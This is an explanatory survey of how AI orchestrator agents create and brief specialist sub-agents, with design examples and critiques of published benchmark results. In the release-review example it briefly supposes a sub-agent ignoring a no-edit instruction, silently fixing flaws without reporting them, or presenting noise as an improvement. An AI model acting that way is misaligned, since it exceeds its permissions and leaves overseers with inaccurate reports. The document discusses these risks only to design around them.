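# Creating specialist sub-agents on demand in language-model agent systems: design, delegation risks and evidence

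## What a sub-agent is and why a system creates one

A sub-agent is an AI agent that another AI agent starts to carry out part of a task. For example, when a user asks a programming assistant for a code review, the assistant might start a second agent that looks only for security holes, works alone and sends back its findings. The orchestrator is the agent that divides the task, creates the sub-agents and combines their results. In some systems it picks sub-agents from a list that a programmer wrote beforehand, while in others it writes a sub-agent's specification itself to suit the subtask. The second approach is called on-demand specialisation.

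### The agent loop

All of these agents run on a large language model, a program that continues text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number, and the model produces its answer one token at a time. A model by itself can only produce text. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run an operation such as listing the files in a folder. The program runs the operation, adds the output to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

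Codex sends the entire history again with every model call, so the input keeps growing. If the instructions and the request take p tokens and each tool call adds k, the input to call i is p + (i − 1)k tokens. With p = 10,000 and k = 5,000 (round figures, for illustration only), the input to the fortieth call is 205,000 tokens, and the total across all forty calls is 4.3 million. Caching avoids much of the repeated computation, as Bolin explains, provided that the beginning of the text stays exactly the same, but it doesn't shorten the text.

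The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can take into account in one call. A long task can exceed this limit, which is called context overflow. Codex handles this by compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter list of items past a set threshold but may lose detail. A model's accuracy can also fall well before the window is full, which is called context degradation.

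Hallucination is a different kind of failure, in which the model produces a fluent statement that is false or that its input does not support. In a code review, the model might warn about a function that the project does not contain, or report that all tests pass when none have run. Tool calls help by putting real file contents and test results into the context, but the model can still summarize them incorrectly.

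### One request, with and without sub-agents

For example, the request "review this change before release" might refer to a change that affects a web shop's login code and one of its database queries.

A single agent lists the changed files, opens the login code, searches for the places that call it, runs the tests (which print hundreds of lines), reads the database schema and times the query. All of this goes into one context. By the time the agent writes its verdict, the request is followed by many logs and half-relevant files. However, if the agent noticed during the security check that the query runs at every login, that fact is still in the context when it turns to performance.

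An orchestrator given the same request looks at the list of changed files and creates two sub-agents, a security reviewer and a performance optimiser. It writes each a handover, the instructions and context the sub-agent starts from. It might tell the security reviewer to check the login change for ways around authentication, check the query for injection, edit nothing, and return each finding with file and line. It tells the performance optimiser which query is slow and asks for a faster one that returns the same rows. Each sub-agent runs its own loop and sends back a report, usually a summary with references to files.

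What each agent sees depends on the product. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a sub-agent normally starts with a fresh context. Anthropic lists what goes into it: the sub-agent's own instructions, the handover, and in most cases the project's standing rules and a snapshot of the repository's state. The earlier conversation does not go in, and neither do files that the main agent has already read. Under those rules the review looks like this:

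| Agent | Starts with | Adds while working | Does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The conversation, including the request | The list of changed files, then two reports | The sub-agents' searches, logs and dead ends |
| Security reviewer | Its instructions, its handover, the project's rules | The login code, its callers, the text of the query | The conversation, the optimiser's timings |
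| Performance optimiser | Its instructions, its handover, the project's rules | The query, the schema, the timings | The conversation, the security findings |

The right-hand column shows the source of the problems. If the user said ten messages ago that the old login path must keep working until December, and the orchestrator leaves this out of the handover, neither sub-agent has that information. If the optimiser proposes caching login results, which the security reviewer would have flagged, only the orchestrator can detect the conflict, because only it has both reports.

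Designers can choose to give a sub-agent recent messages from the conversation along with the task description. *Multi-agent delegation*, a guide to the Genkit framework for building AI applications, describes a setting for how many messages to include. At zero, the sub-agent receives only the task description.

Using the round figures above, two sub-agents making twenty calls each would each have a longest context of 105,000 tokens, compared with 205,000 for the single agent. The total would also fall, to 2.3 million, because neither sub-agent re-reads the other's history. But this estimate leaves out the orchestrator's calls and assumes that the two sub-agents never open the same file, although here both need the query. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the feature in Codex, warns that these workflows use more tokens than comparable single-agent runs because each sub-agent does its own model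 and tool work. The guide's sample prompt, which is similar to the case here, asks for one sub-agent each on security risks, test gaps and maintainability, then a summary by category.

### Three designs

When delegating, the orchestrator has more to decide in some systems than in others. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three designs on that basis.

With predefined roles, a person writes the specialists in advance. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives a sample file for a code reviewer, with a name, a description of its use, a model, short instructions and a list of three tools that only read or search. The orchestrator chooses a specialist by reading the descriptions. Genkit does much the same by turning each specialist, such as a researcher, into a tool that the model calls like any other. Ruan and colleagues object that no fixed list covers all the subtasks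 in open-ended work, and that somebody has to write and maintain the list.

An isolated thread is a general-purpose agent that starts with an empty context and is used to keep intermediate work out of the main context. Ruan and colleagues classify two 2025 systems as isolated threads: THREAD, in which agents spawn further agents for subproblems, and Context-Folding, which branches off for a subtask and then compresses the branch into a short summary.

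In the on-demand design, the orchestrator creates a specialist at run time by choosing its instruction, context, tools and model. Ruan and colleagues' AOrchestra system works this way.

For the release review, an orchestrator with predefined roles might have a code reviewer but no database performance specialist, so it would have to give the database work to a general agent or do it itself. An orchestrator that uses isolated threads would start two blank agents and assign them different files. An on-demand orchestrator could create a reviewer for this particular login scheme, without permission to edit, and an optimiser with access to a test database and a profiler (a tool that measures where a program spends its time).

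The categories overlap more than the scheme suggests, and its inventors have a system of the third kind to promote. They class Claude Code under static roles, but its orchestrator writes a new handover for every delegation and can choose the model at that moment. It can also write a new role file during the session, which Anthropic says takes effect within a few seconds. Similarly, an on-demand specialist with the same tools and model as its creator differs from an isolated thread only in the wording of its instruction. Whether that wording changes the quality of the work is an empirical question.

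### Pipelines, handoffs and peer agents

In a fixed pipeline, a programmer sets the steps and their order, though a model may carry out each step. A code-review pipeline, for example, might put every change through a security check, a performance check and a summary, even when the change only corrects a spelling mistake in a comment. Anthropic's *Orchestrator workers* (2024) distinguishes this design from an orchestrator, which works out the subtasks from the input, and recommends predefined parallel steps when the subtasks are predictable.

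Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes dynamic workflows, which fall on both sides of that distinction. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes a short program for the task, and the program then starts the sub-agents. Anthropic distinguishes this from ordinary orchestration by where the plan is kept. An ordinary orchestrator decides turn by turn what to start next, and every result enters a context window. A workflow keeps the loop and the intermediate results in the program, and only the final answer reaches the main agent's context. The workflow therefore runs like a pipeline, but a model writes it for a single task.

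In a handoff, one agent transfers the conversation to another. For example, a customer-service agent passes a caller's whole exchange to a billing agent, which answers the caller from then on and returns nothing to the first agent. Claude Code's fork, a variant of the sub-agent, also inherits the entire conversation, but it returns a result to the main agent, which stays in charge.

Peer agents message each other, and none of them has to be in charge. Claude Code's agent teams fall between peers and sub-agents, because the sessions exchange messages but one session starts and supervises the others. Ordinary sub-agents in Claude Code can also message other named agents if they have the messaging tool. They are still sub-agents because another agent created them for a subtask and receives their report.

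### From job titles to run-time specifications

Early systems gave agents roles like those in a human organisation. MetaGPT (2023), as Ruan and colleagues describe it, modelled its agents on a software company, with roles such as product manager and architect, and had them communicate through predefined protocols. AutoAgents, from the same year, assembled a different team for each task, but Ruan and colleagues say it still ran the team through a fixed workflow. Generating roles at run time therefore predates the current products. A newer development is an orchestrator, like AOrchestra's, that reads each sub-agent's report before deciding which agent to create next.

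Anthropic's guide of December 2024 gives an intermediate example. One model call analysed a request for a water-bottle advertisement and proposed three angles (technical, emotional and practical), then a separate call wrote the copy for each angle. These later calls received specialised instructions and the original task, but they had no tools and no loop, so they were not agents in the sense used above.

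Coding products adopted sub-agents in 2025. In July of that year, Anthropic presented the ones in Claude Code as "pre-configured AI personalities". Its current documentation opens with side tasks that would flood the main conversation with search results and logs, so the emphasis has shifted from personality towards managing context. Codex sub-agents became generally available on 16 March 2026. In a blog post that day, *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, Willison wrote that they were very similar to Claude Code's, with a few default roles plus custom ones that users define in files, and that coding agents now widely supported the pattern. As of May 2026, Codex created sub-agents only when the user explicitly asked, while Claude Code delegates unprompted when a task matches a role's description. Claude Code added dynamic workflows at the end of that month.

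### The claimed benefits

Some of the reasons vendors give for using sub-agents only describe how a sub-agent can be configured: it can have fewer permissions than its creator, or run on a cheaper model. Four other reasons are claims about results and need testing.

The first reason to create a sub-agent is expertise. A sub-agent with instructions, tools and perhaps a model chosen for the subtask should do it better than a generalist, and Ruan and colleagues say that tailored capabilities substantially improve accuracy. But because several things change at once, it is hard to tell which of them caused an improvement. If a sub-agent set up as a performance optimiser does well, the reason may be that it has a profiler, and its job title may have made no difference.

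Another reason to create sub-agents is to keep the main agent's context clean. OpenAI's guide argues that exploration notes, test logs and error traces bury useful information and make a session less reliable over time, and that sub-agents keep this material out of the main thread. How well this works depends on whether a sub-agent's short report keeps the details that matter later. Anthropic's documentation also notes that many sub-agents returning detailed results can fill up the main context too.

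The most believable reason to create sub-agents is that working in parallel saves time. Two ten-minute reviews take about ten minutes when run side by side, if neither needs the other's result. But each sub-agent must first gather context that the main agent may already have, which reduces the time saved. OpenAI recommends starting with tasks that mostly involve reading, because agents that edit code at the same time can create conflicts.

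Much of the hope that sub-agents will reduce hallucination rests on independent checking. Anthropic reports that Claude tends to prefer its own findings when asked to verify them, and proposes using a separate agent that did not produce the findings. But if that agent runs on the same model, it may well miss the same errors, so a fresh context makes it only partly independent.

Sub-agents usually use more computation, which complicates all four claims. A system with two reviewers and a verifier may beat a single agent only because it used more tokens, and the single agent might have caught the same bug by reading the code change a second time. Only a comparison that gives both systems the same computation budget can separate the effect of the sub-agents from the effect of the extra computation.

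## How an orchestrator specifies a new specialist

To create a sub-agent on demand, an orchestrator has to choose its instruction, context, tools and model. Ruan and colleagues write these four choices as a tuple, Φ = (I, C, T, M). The instruction states the subtask and how to tell when it is done, and the context is the background that the orchestrator selects for that subtask.

I and C determine what information the sub-agent starts with, while T and M determine what it can do. This distinction helps explain failures. If the security reviewer was not told that the old login path must stay, using a stronger model will not supply the missing fact. Similarly, lengthening the instruction will not produce a measurement when the performance optimiser has no way to time a query.

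The orchestrator in AOrchestra has only two actions. Delegate(Φ) starts a sub-agent with the specification Φ, and Finish(y) ends the task and returns the answer y. Because the orchestrator cannot open a file or search the web, it has to create a sub-agent even to look up a single line, and it gets information about files and web pages only through sub-agents' reports. In many other systems, the main agent can do some of the work itself and delegates only when that seems worthwhile.

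### One cycle of delegation

At step t, the orchestrator's state s_t contains the user's request and a history of the subtasks so far. The orchestrator compares the two, picks a subtask that still needs doing, fills in the four fields and calls Delegate(Φ_t). The surrounding program starts an agent on model M_t that can use only the tools in T_t. This agent returns a report, o_t, which includes any error messages. The program adds the report to the history, which gives the next state, s_{t+1} = δ(s_t, a_t, o_t), where a_t is the action just taken and δ is the update rule. The orchestrator reads the new history and either delegates again or finishes.

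In their experiments, Ruan and colleagues allowed the orchestrator ten attempts and each sub-agent fifty steps. After each sub-agent stopped, a separate model call read the record of its work and summarised which requirements it had met and which remained, so the orchestrator didn't have to rely on the sub-agent's own account. Running one sub-agent at a time is slower than running them in parallel, but it lets the orchestrator adapt each specification to the previous report.

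The formal objective is to maximise the expected value of 1{Success(G)} − λ · Cost(τ). The first term is 1 if the system achieves the user's goal G and 0 otherwise, τ is the full record of the run, and λ is the weight on cost. With λ at zero, another attempt is worth making whenever it has any chance of helping. In practice, the orchestrator's prompt just lists the price of each model and the number of attempts left.

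One published run shows this cycle. The task was to find how many of the "twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac" have a visible hand in a 2015 Metropolitan Museum of Art exhibition named after that year's zodiac animal. In its first handover, the orchestrator pointed to museum objects 1975.1.784 to 1975.1.795, an incorrect range from the model's memory. The sub-agent reported that these were unrelated works, so in the next handover the orchestrator warned against using them and suggested a different set. The fifth sub-agent ran out of time, but it had noticed that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator included this in the sixth sub-agent's context. Later sub-agents checked the other figures, and the orchestrator finished at the tenth step with the correct answer, 11, at a total cost of $3.06.

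All nine handovers in this run specify the same model and list no tools, so only the instruction and context changed. AOrchestra's technical definition of the delegation call requires only an instruction and a model, and leaves context and tools optional. For the two programming benchmarks, the output format in the orchestrator's prompt has no field for tools. Although the system can build a specialist from an instruction, context, a model and tools, much of the time it was writing a better handover for the same general agent.

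### Specifications for the release review

In the release review from the previous section, suppose that a first sub-agent has listed the changed files and found that the database query runs at every login. The orchestrator could then write this specification for a security reviewer (the file and tool names are invented):

```
INSTRUCTION
Review the login change for ways to bypass authentication. Check
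whether user input can alter the database query (SQL injection).
Read every place that calls the changed login function. Do not
edit anything. For each finding, give the file, the line, the
steps an attacker would take and how certain you are. List any
caller you did not read.
```

CONTEXT
The change affects auth/login.py and db/find_customer.sql.
The old login path has to keep working until December, so a weakness in it counts as a finding but its existence does not.

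TOOLS
read_file, search_text, show_changes

MODEL
The strongest one available
```

The reviewer gets read-only tools because its job is to judge the code. If it could edit, it might fix a flaw without reporting it or change code that someone else is testing. It is also instructed not to edit, but a model can ignore an instruction, and leaving out the editing tools enforces it. This protection fails if the tool list includes a general command line, since a shell command can overwrite a file. The sub-agents that Ruan and colleagues ran on programming tasks all had a command line.

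With read-only tools, the reviewer cannot run an attack to see whether it works, so some of its findings will be suspicions. The orchestrator therefore asks for the attacker's steps, which it can pass to another sub-agent that has a test server. It also asks the reviewer to list any callers it did not read, because "no problems found" could otherwise mean either that the reviewer checked everything or that it stopped early.

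The performance optimiser needs different fields:

```
INSTRUCTION
Make the query in db/find_customer.sql faster. It must return the
same rows in the same order. Time it before changing anything,
then time each new version ten times and compare the medians. Do
not cache login results and do not change auth/login.py. Return
the new query, both timings and the test results. If no version
is at least 20% faster, keep the original and report that.
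```

CONTEXT
The query runs at every login, on the old path and the new one.
The old path has to keep working until December.
The test database holds a copy of the customer table.

TOOLS
read_file, search_text, edit_query (in a separate copy of the
project), run_tests, run_benchmark (on the test database)

MODEL
A cheaper one
```

The benchmark runner lets the optimiser measure whether a change makes a query faster, instead of only arguing that it should. The tests matter just as much, because a query that leaves out rows may also be fast. The ban on caching login results prevents the conflict with the security review that came up earlier. The 20% threshold lets the optimiser finish without a result, so it has less reason to present noise as an improvement.

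The cheaper model is a reasonable choice here because the tests and timings will expose most bad attempts. Nothing comparable checks the security review. If the reviewer misses a vulnerability, its report looks the same as if there were none, so a stronger model is worth paying for there.

Neither specification begins by telling the model that it is a world-class expert. Such persona prompts may or may not help, but these instructions are specific without one.

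Some important details don't fit neatly into the four fields. For instance, the optimiser should work in a separate copy of the project, but the example has to specify this in the description of a tool. The state of the machine doesn't fit neatly either. In AOrchestra's Terminal-Bench runs, every new sub-agent started in a fresh container, an isolated environment without the software that the last sub-agent had installed. The orchestrator therefore had to list the commands that worked so that the next sub-agent could repeat them.

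### AOrchestra's results

Ruan and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks. GAIA's validation set has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has tasks on a Linux command line, and in SWE-bench Verified an agent must fix real bugs in open-source projects. To save money, they sampled 70 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and 100 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks.

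AOrchestra was compared with a plain single agent, two open agent programs (OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent), and Claude Code. The table gives the results with Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model from late 2025. Each cell shows the percentage of tasks solved in one try, followed by the percentage solved in at least one of three tries.

| System | GAIA | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 49.09 / 66.06 | 28.57 / 47.14 | 64 / 82 |
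| OpenHands | 66.06 / 72.73 | 31.43 / 51.43 | 48 / 66 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 58.18 / 68.48 | 34.29 / 50.00 | 56 / 85 |
| Claude Code | not reported | 32.86 / 48.57 | 22 / 42 |
| AOrchestra | 80.00 / 86.06 | 52.86 / 57.14 | 82 / 86 |

These are large gains, but AOrchestra also cost far more to run. On GAIA it cost $0.79 per task, against $0.07 for the plain agent on the same model. Every single-agent system could take up to 500 steps, the same total as ten sub-agents with fifty steps each, but a single agent usually stops once it has a candidate answer, so equal step limits did not ensure equal spending.

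The second numbers in the table give a rough idea of how much of AOrchestra's advantage might come from extra attempts. OpenHands solved 36 of the 70 Terminal-Bench tasks in three tries, while AOrchestra solved 37 in one. On SWE-bench, the plain agent with three tries matched AOrchestra's 82%, and mini-SWE-agent did slightly better. On GAIA, AOrchestra still had a clear lead over the best single agent with three tries. This comparison favors the single agents, because a task counts as solved if any of the three answers is right, even if the agent can't tell which one. But AOrchestra's "one try" can include ten sub-agents, with a model reviewing the work of each.

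The advantage was also much smaller when the sub-agents ran on other models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, AOrchestra solved one more Terminal-Bench task and two more SWE-bench tasks than the best competitor. With DeepSeek V3.2, it solved 76% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 84% for mini-SWE-agent, which contradicts Ruan and colleagues' claim that their system consistently outperforms the others. The orchestrator ran on Gemini 3 Flash throughout, so in these comparisons AOrchestra had the benefit of a second model that its competitors lacked.

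AOrchestra does compare well on cost in one case. With DeepSeek sub-agents, it reached 67.87% on GAIA for $0.14 a task, while a plain agent on the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 53.93% for $0.19. A user who cares only about cost may therefore do better by delegating to a cheap model. The comparison is weaker evidence about specialisation, because the models differ and the same money buys many more DeepSeek tokens.

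The comparison with predefined roles is weak. Claude Code is the only competitor that Ruan and colleagues describe as able to create sub-agents, and it scored 22% on SWE-bench with Gemini and 25% with Anthropic's Haiku. A plain agent scored 64% and 63% with the same models. It's hard to believe that Anthropic's coding product makes Anthropic's own model so much worse at fixing bugs, so a problem with the test set-up seems more likely. These scores don't affect AOrchestra's lead over the best competitor, but they can't show that on-demand specialists beat predefined ones.

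The reported headline gains are also inconsistent. The abstract reports a 16.28% relative improvement over the strongest competitor, the conclusion reports 16.28 percentage points, and the results section reports 22.13%. In the table, AOrchestra leads the best competitor by 13.94 points on GAIA, 18.57 on Terminal-Bench and 18 on SWE-bench, an average of 16.84. The 22.13 figure is the gap between AOrchestra's average over the three benchmarks and mini-SWE-agent's. The text also reports a Terminal-Bench lead of 64.29 points, which is impossible given the scores. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Ruan and colleagues change the name of the instruction to "task" and list the four parts in a different order, but they repeat the 16.28%.

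### Which of the four fields helped

Ruan and colleagues tested the context field on 50 GAIA tasks by varying what the orchestrator passed to sub-agents while keeping their model, tools and standing prompt the same. Accuracy was 86% when sub-agents received only their instruction, 84% when they also received all of the orchestrator's context, and 96% when the orchestrator selected what to include. A plausible explanation is that sub-agents without context lack clues from earlier steps, while those given all of it have to work through irrelevant material.

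However, the gap between selected context and none is only five tasks, and it may be four. When the scores for GAIA's three difficulty levels are combined, the three versions have 42, 42 and 46 correct answers out of 50, or 84%, 84% and 92%, which doesn't match the printed averages. Chance could easily produce a difference of four. The sample contained only four questions from the hardest level, and all three versions solved three of them, whereas on the full set of 165 questions AOrchestra solved 61.5% of the hardest ones.

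Ruan and colleagues also varied the sub-agents' model while keeping the orchestrator on Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy on GAIA ranged from 60.61% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 80.00% with Gemini 3 Flash. When the orchestrator could choose among several models for its sub-agents, it scored 72.12% and cost $0.70 a task, compared with $0.79 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the orchestrator's instructions over five rounds, using results and costs from earlier runs. This raised accuracy to 75.15%, a gain of five questions out of 165, and lowered the cost to $0.57. The orchestrator was still less accurate than when all its sub-agents used Gemini 3 Flash, so saving money may be the better reason to let it choose.

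No experiment in the main text isolates the effect of the instruction or the tools. The closest one changed the sub-agents' internal program on Terminal-Bench and kept the orchestrator. Sub-agents built like the plain agent reached 48.57%, against 28.57% for the plain agent alone, and sub-agents built like mini-SWE-agent reached 44.29%, against 34.29% for mini-SWE-agent alone. The orchestrator therefore improved results with more than one kind of sub-agent, but it introduced repeated attempts, trace reviews and tailored handovers all at once. A useful control would keep the attempts and reviews but give every sub-agent the user's original request and the full set of tools, to test whether the specialists add anything.

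The quality of the orchestrator matters. A system with Qwen3-8B, a small model, as the orchestrator and Gemini 3 Flash as the sub-agent reached 56.97% accuracy on GAIA. Accuracy rose to 68.48% after Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,000 orchestration runs recorded from Gemini, so the skill of dividing and specifying work can be learned to some extent. However, the trained orchestrator also made 56% more attempts, and the cost per task rose from $0.36 to $0.68, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

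### Role files, labels and shared pools

Coding products such as Claude Code and Codex split the specification between a role file and the handover. For the security reviewer above, the role file would ban editing, set the format for findings and list the read-only tools, since these apply to every review. The handover would give the names of the changed files and the December deadline.

One advantage of a role file is that a person can read it before any agent uses it. This matters most for tools, because in a fully on-demand system the model that assigns the work also decides which tools the worker can use. But a reviewer agent whose file allows only reading can't confirm a suspected problem if doing so requires a running server, so the orchestrator has to find another role or write a new one.

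*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a more mechanical method for small models that run on a user's own hardware. Its system, effGen, first scores the request from 0 to 10 using a weighted sum of five factors: length (15%), number of requirements (25%), and breadth of subject, need for tools and depth of reasoning (20% each). One agent handles any request that scores below 7. If the score is 7 or higher, the same small model splits the request and gives each subtask one of seven labels, such as research, coding or analysis.

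The program then fills in the rest of the specification by rule. The sub-agent runs on its parent's model and, by default, gets all its parent's tools. Its standing prompt comes from the label. It can take at most half as many steps as its parent, and its time limit is the parent's divided by the number of subtasks. A setting determines whether it shares its parent's memory or starts with an empty one.

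Giving a sub-agent a general label such as "analysis" specialises it much less than writing a specification for its subtask. A security reviewer and a performance optimiser might both get that label, and would then share the same model, tools and standing prompt. Only the description of the subtask would differ. Srivastava and colleagues note that the current code records information about each sub-agent but does not build a fully independent agent.

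Another weakness of the score is that it depends on the wording of the request. "Review this change before release" is short and counts as one requirement, so its length and number of requirements contribute only 0.8 points. Even with the highest possible values for the other three factors, the total is 6.6, which is too low for effGen to create a sub-agent, however large the change.

Splitting tasks improved accuracy in tests by Srivastava and colleagues, who used Qwen2.5 models from 2024 and averaged results over 13 benchmarks. Without the splitting step, accuracy fell from 47.44% to 44.12% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 70.97% to 65.48% for one with 32 billion. The researchers did not test the specialist labels separately from the splitting.

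*OpenSage* (2026) describes a system between the fixed role file and the disposable specialist. A parent agent calls a tool to create a sub-agent at run time, and the sub-agent's definition, including its tools, goes into a shared pool. To use it, the parent calls another tool with the sub-agent's name and a task. In one mode, the parent can run several sub-agents from the pool in parallel, assign a model to each and get back a summary of their answers. For each of these runs, the program makes a working copy of the sub-agent and deletes the copy when the run ends. The definition stays in the pool, so an orchestrator that wrote a good security reviewer for one change could use it again for the next.

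### Keeping specialists that work

Most specialists created on demand start with no experience of the job. In *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems*, Vu, Ayyanar and colleagues (2026) argue that this wastes effort because the system must rediscover a good design for every request. Their system, ASPEC, finds specialists in advance, trains them on practice problems and keeps them.

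In the discovery stage, a model called the Architect works through a set of practice problems and proposes specialists. Each specialist combines a general method, such as step-by-step reasoning or a debate between several model calls, with an identity and a list of working principles. The Architect writes three versions of each proposal, and another model call picks the best. The Architect can merge two specialists, and it must merge or delete some when the pool grows too large. The system then selects up to five specialists that performed well and differ from one another.

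In the training stage, each selected specialist solves more practice problems and writes down what it learned, while the underlying model stays the same. A physics specialist, for example, noted that it should always normalise a wavefunction before calculating an expectation value. When a similar problem comes up later, the system adds the relevant notes to the specialist's context.

During use, a small neural network determines for each new question whether to keep the current team or call the Architect to assemble a new one from the same pool. Calling the Architect is expensive. Without the network, the cost more than doubled and accuracy was almost the same.

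Vu and colleagues ran their main tests on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, ASPEC scored 62.8%, while the model alone scored 56.3% and ASPEC without its specialists scored 57.4%. Removing the specialists also raised the cost of the test from $0.88 to $2.26, because the Architect built larger teams of generalists in their place. ASPEC scored 61.4% with specialists but without their notes. The experience recorded in those notes, which is the main reason for keeping specialists, therefore added only 1.4 points, and most of the gain came from the prompts that the Architect had written and selected.

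Keeping specialists can be roughly compared with writing new ones by setting ASPEC against EvoAgent, which generates specialists automatically but doesn't retain their experience. EvoAgent scored 61.5% on GPQA in one of the paper's tables and 61.8% in another, so ASPEC led by about one point. The test cost $1.45 with EvoAgent and $0.88 with ASPEC, but ASPEC also needed $1.38 of training. At those prices, ASPEC becomes cheaper overall on the third run of a test this size. The main advantage of keeping specialists is therefore lower cost, which depends on similar work recurring often enough.

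Vu and colleagues also tested specialists trained only on mathematics or science on programming problems and a broad exam. These specialists did as well as the full system or slightly better. The researchers attributed this to broad reasoning strategies the specialists had learned along with their expertise, and to the lack of generalists for the Architect to fall back on. If so, the term "specialist" is somewhat misleading, since a prompt that helps equally in physics and programming is a better general prompt.

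ASPEC's tests also differ from code review, because many of its specialists reason about a self-contained question and never inspect a project. A reviewer that remembered a project's conventions and past bugs might gain more from its notes than a physics specialist did, and Vu and colleagues suggest this as future work. The notes would also need maintenance. For example, a security reviewer's note that the old login path must stay would be wrong in January.

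## When to create sub-agents and how to divide the work

An orchestrator should delegate a subtask when the expected gain in quality or time outweighs the time and tokens needed to brief the sub-agent, run it and merge its result. Briefing includes writing the handover and having the sub-agent re-read what the orchestrator already knows. Merging means reading the report, checking it and reconciling it with other results. If a person must approve the outcome, their time counts too.

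Suppose a single agent needs t minutes for each of two reviews, or 2t in total. Two sub-agents working in parallel need t + 5 minutes if the handovers take one minute, each sub-agent spends two minutes gathering context, and combining the reports takes another two. Delegation then saves time only if each review takes longer than five minutes. Ten-minute reviews would take 15 minutes in total instead of 20, but two-minute reviews would take seven instead of four.

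The gain in quality is harder to estimate, because the orchestrator has to judge it in advance. A subtask is a good candidate if a short handover can describe it completely, if it requires reading much more than the sub-agent will report back, and if the result is easy to check. One good candidate is searching a codebase for every caller of a login function. "Tidy up the login code" meets none of these conditions, because what counts as tidy depends on the rest of the project and on what the user has said.

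*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight types. The orchestrator could not use tools itself, so it had to create sub-agents for everything, choosing their models from a shared pool. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33.05 as an orchestrator and 23.76 as a single agent. But on batch downloading, which looks ideal for dividing among sub-agents, it scored 34.30 as an orchestrator and 40.11 alone. It might have avoided that loss if it could have done the small jobs itself. Spending more improved accuracy on mathematics and batch downloading, but not reliably on five of the other six task types.

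Gao and colleagues had a language model rate how well the orchestrators divided tasks, delegated them and combined the results. Combining the results consistently scored lowest. Designers who count only the tokens that sub-agents use will therefore underestimate the drawbacks of delegation.

### How much time parallel work can save

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives an upper limit on the time that parallel work can save. If p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and n is the number of workers, the speed-up is

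S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 80% of the work can be divided evenly among 8 sub-agents (p = 0.8, n = 8), the speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 3.3 times. Even with unlimited sub-agents, it could not exceed 5 times, because the other 20% of the work takes as long as before.

The formula leaves out the time spent briefing sub-agents and merging their results. Suppose this work takes the orchestrator an extra 1% of the original running time for each sub-agent. Eight sub-agents then give a speed-up of 2.6 times, about the best available, while twenty give 2.3 and forty only 1.6. The 1% is invented, but if overhead grows with the number of sub-agents, adding more eventually makes the system slower.

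Gao and colleagues found that running more sub-agents at once did not necessarily save more time. They measured the average number running at once and compared the actual time with the time the same work would have taken in sequence. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Orchestrators lose the benefit of parallel work when sub-agents wait for each other or repeat each other's steps.

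Result quality can also level off as agents are added. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) describes a physics search in which agents that shared their findings outperformed isolated agents with the same brief, quota and tools. On one of the two physical models, the best score rose from 7.06 with five agents to 10.56 with 18, but only to 10.76 with 48. On the other model, five agents did slightly better than 18 or 48.

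### Where to divide a task

A dependency graph shows which subtasks need the results of others. In the release review, listing the changed files comes first. The security review and the query optimisation both need that list but not each other's results, so they can run in parallel. The final test needs both. If these four steps take 1, 10, 25 and 4 minutes, a single agent takes 40 minutes and the parallel version takes 30, the total time along the longest chain in the graph. Splitting up the optimisation might reduce this further, but a faster security review would not, because the final test would still have to wait for the optimisation.

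A graph drawn at the start can be wrong, however, and the plan for a large project needs revising as agents discover what the work involves. Cursor, which sells a code editor with AI agents, had an agent draw a graph for building a web browser, and people then started agents for the separate tasks. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more work got done, but the results weren't much better, because the agents could not communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole.

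Some independent steps don't need sub-agents, because a single agent can run them as parallel tool calls. For example, an agent that only needs to open three files at the same time can do so without briefing sub-agents. *ParaAgent* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model that learned to make up to three tool calls at once, in an order set by a dependency graph.

Dividing a task into independent parts usually works better than dividing it by job title. Moonshot, which makes the AI product Kimi, gives the example of finding the top three creators in each of 100 niche YouTube domains. The orchestrator creates one sub-agent per domain, and none needs anything from the others. A designer, a programmer and a tester working on one feature mostly wait for each other, so p in Amdahl's formula, the share of the work that can run in parallel, is close to zero. Information can also be lost each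 time one passes work to another.

Dividing work by job title makes more sense when the roles involve separate questions about the same material or need different permissions. For example, a security reviewer and a performance optimiser may both read the same login query, but each can do most of its work without the other, and only the optimiser needs to edit code.

When one part is still too large, a planner can hand it to another planner, which divides it again. This recursive planning limits how much any one agent has to read. If ten sub-planners each supervise ten workers, the main planner reads ten reports instead of 100. But the extra layer also adds a handover of instructions and a summary of findings, which are drawbacks.

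### Cognition's argument against parallel agents

The best-known case against dividing work this way is *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), which Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published in June 2025. Yan's example is a request to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The sub-agent assigned the background misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the one assigned the bird builds one that moves nothing like the bird in the game. The orchestrator then has to combine two parts that don't fit together.

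Yan argues that sending both sub-agents the user's original request would not solve the problem, because the conversation and the orchestrator's earlier tool calls may also affect what the request means. His first principle is therefore to share full records of agents' work instead of individual messages.

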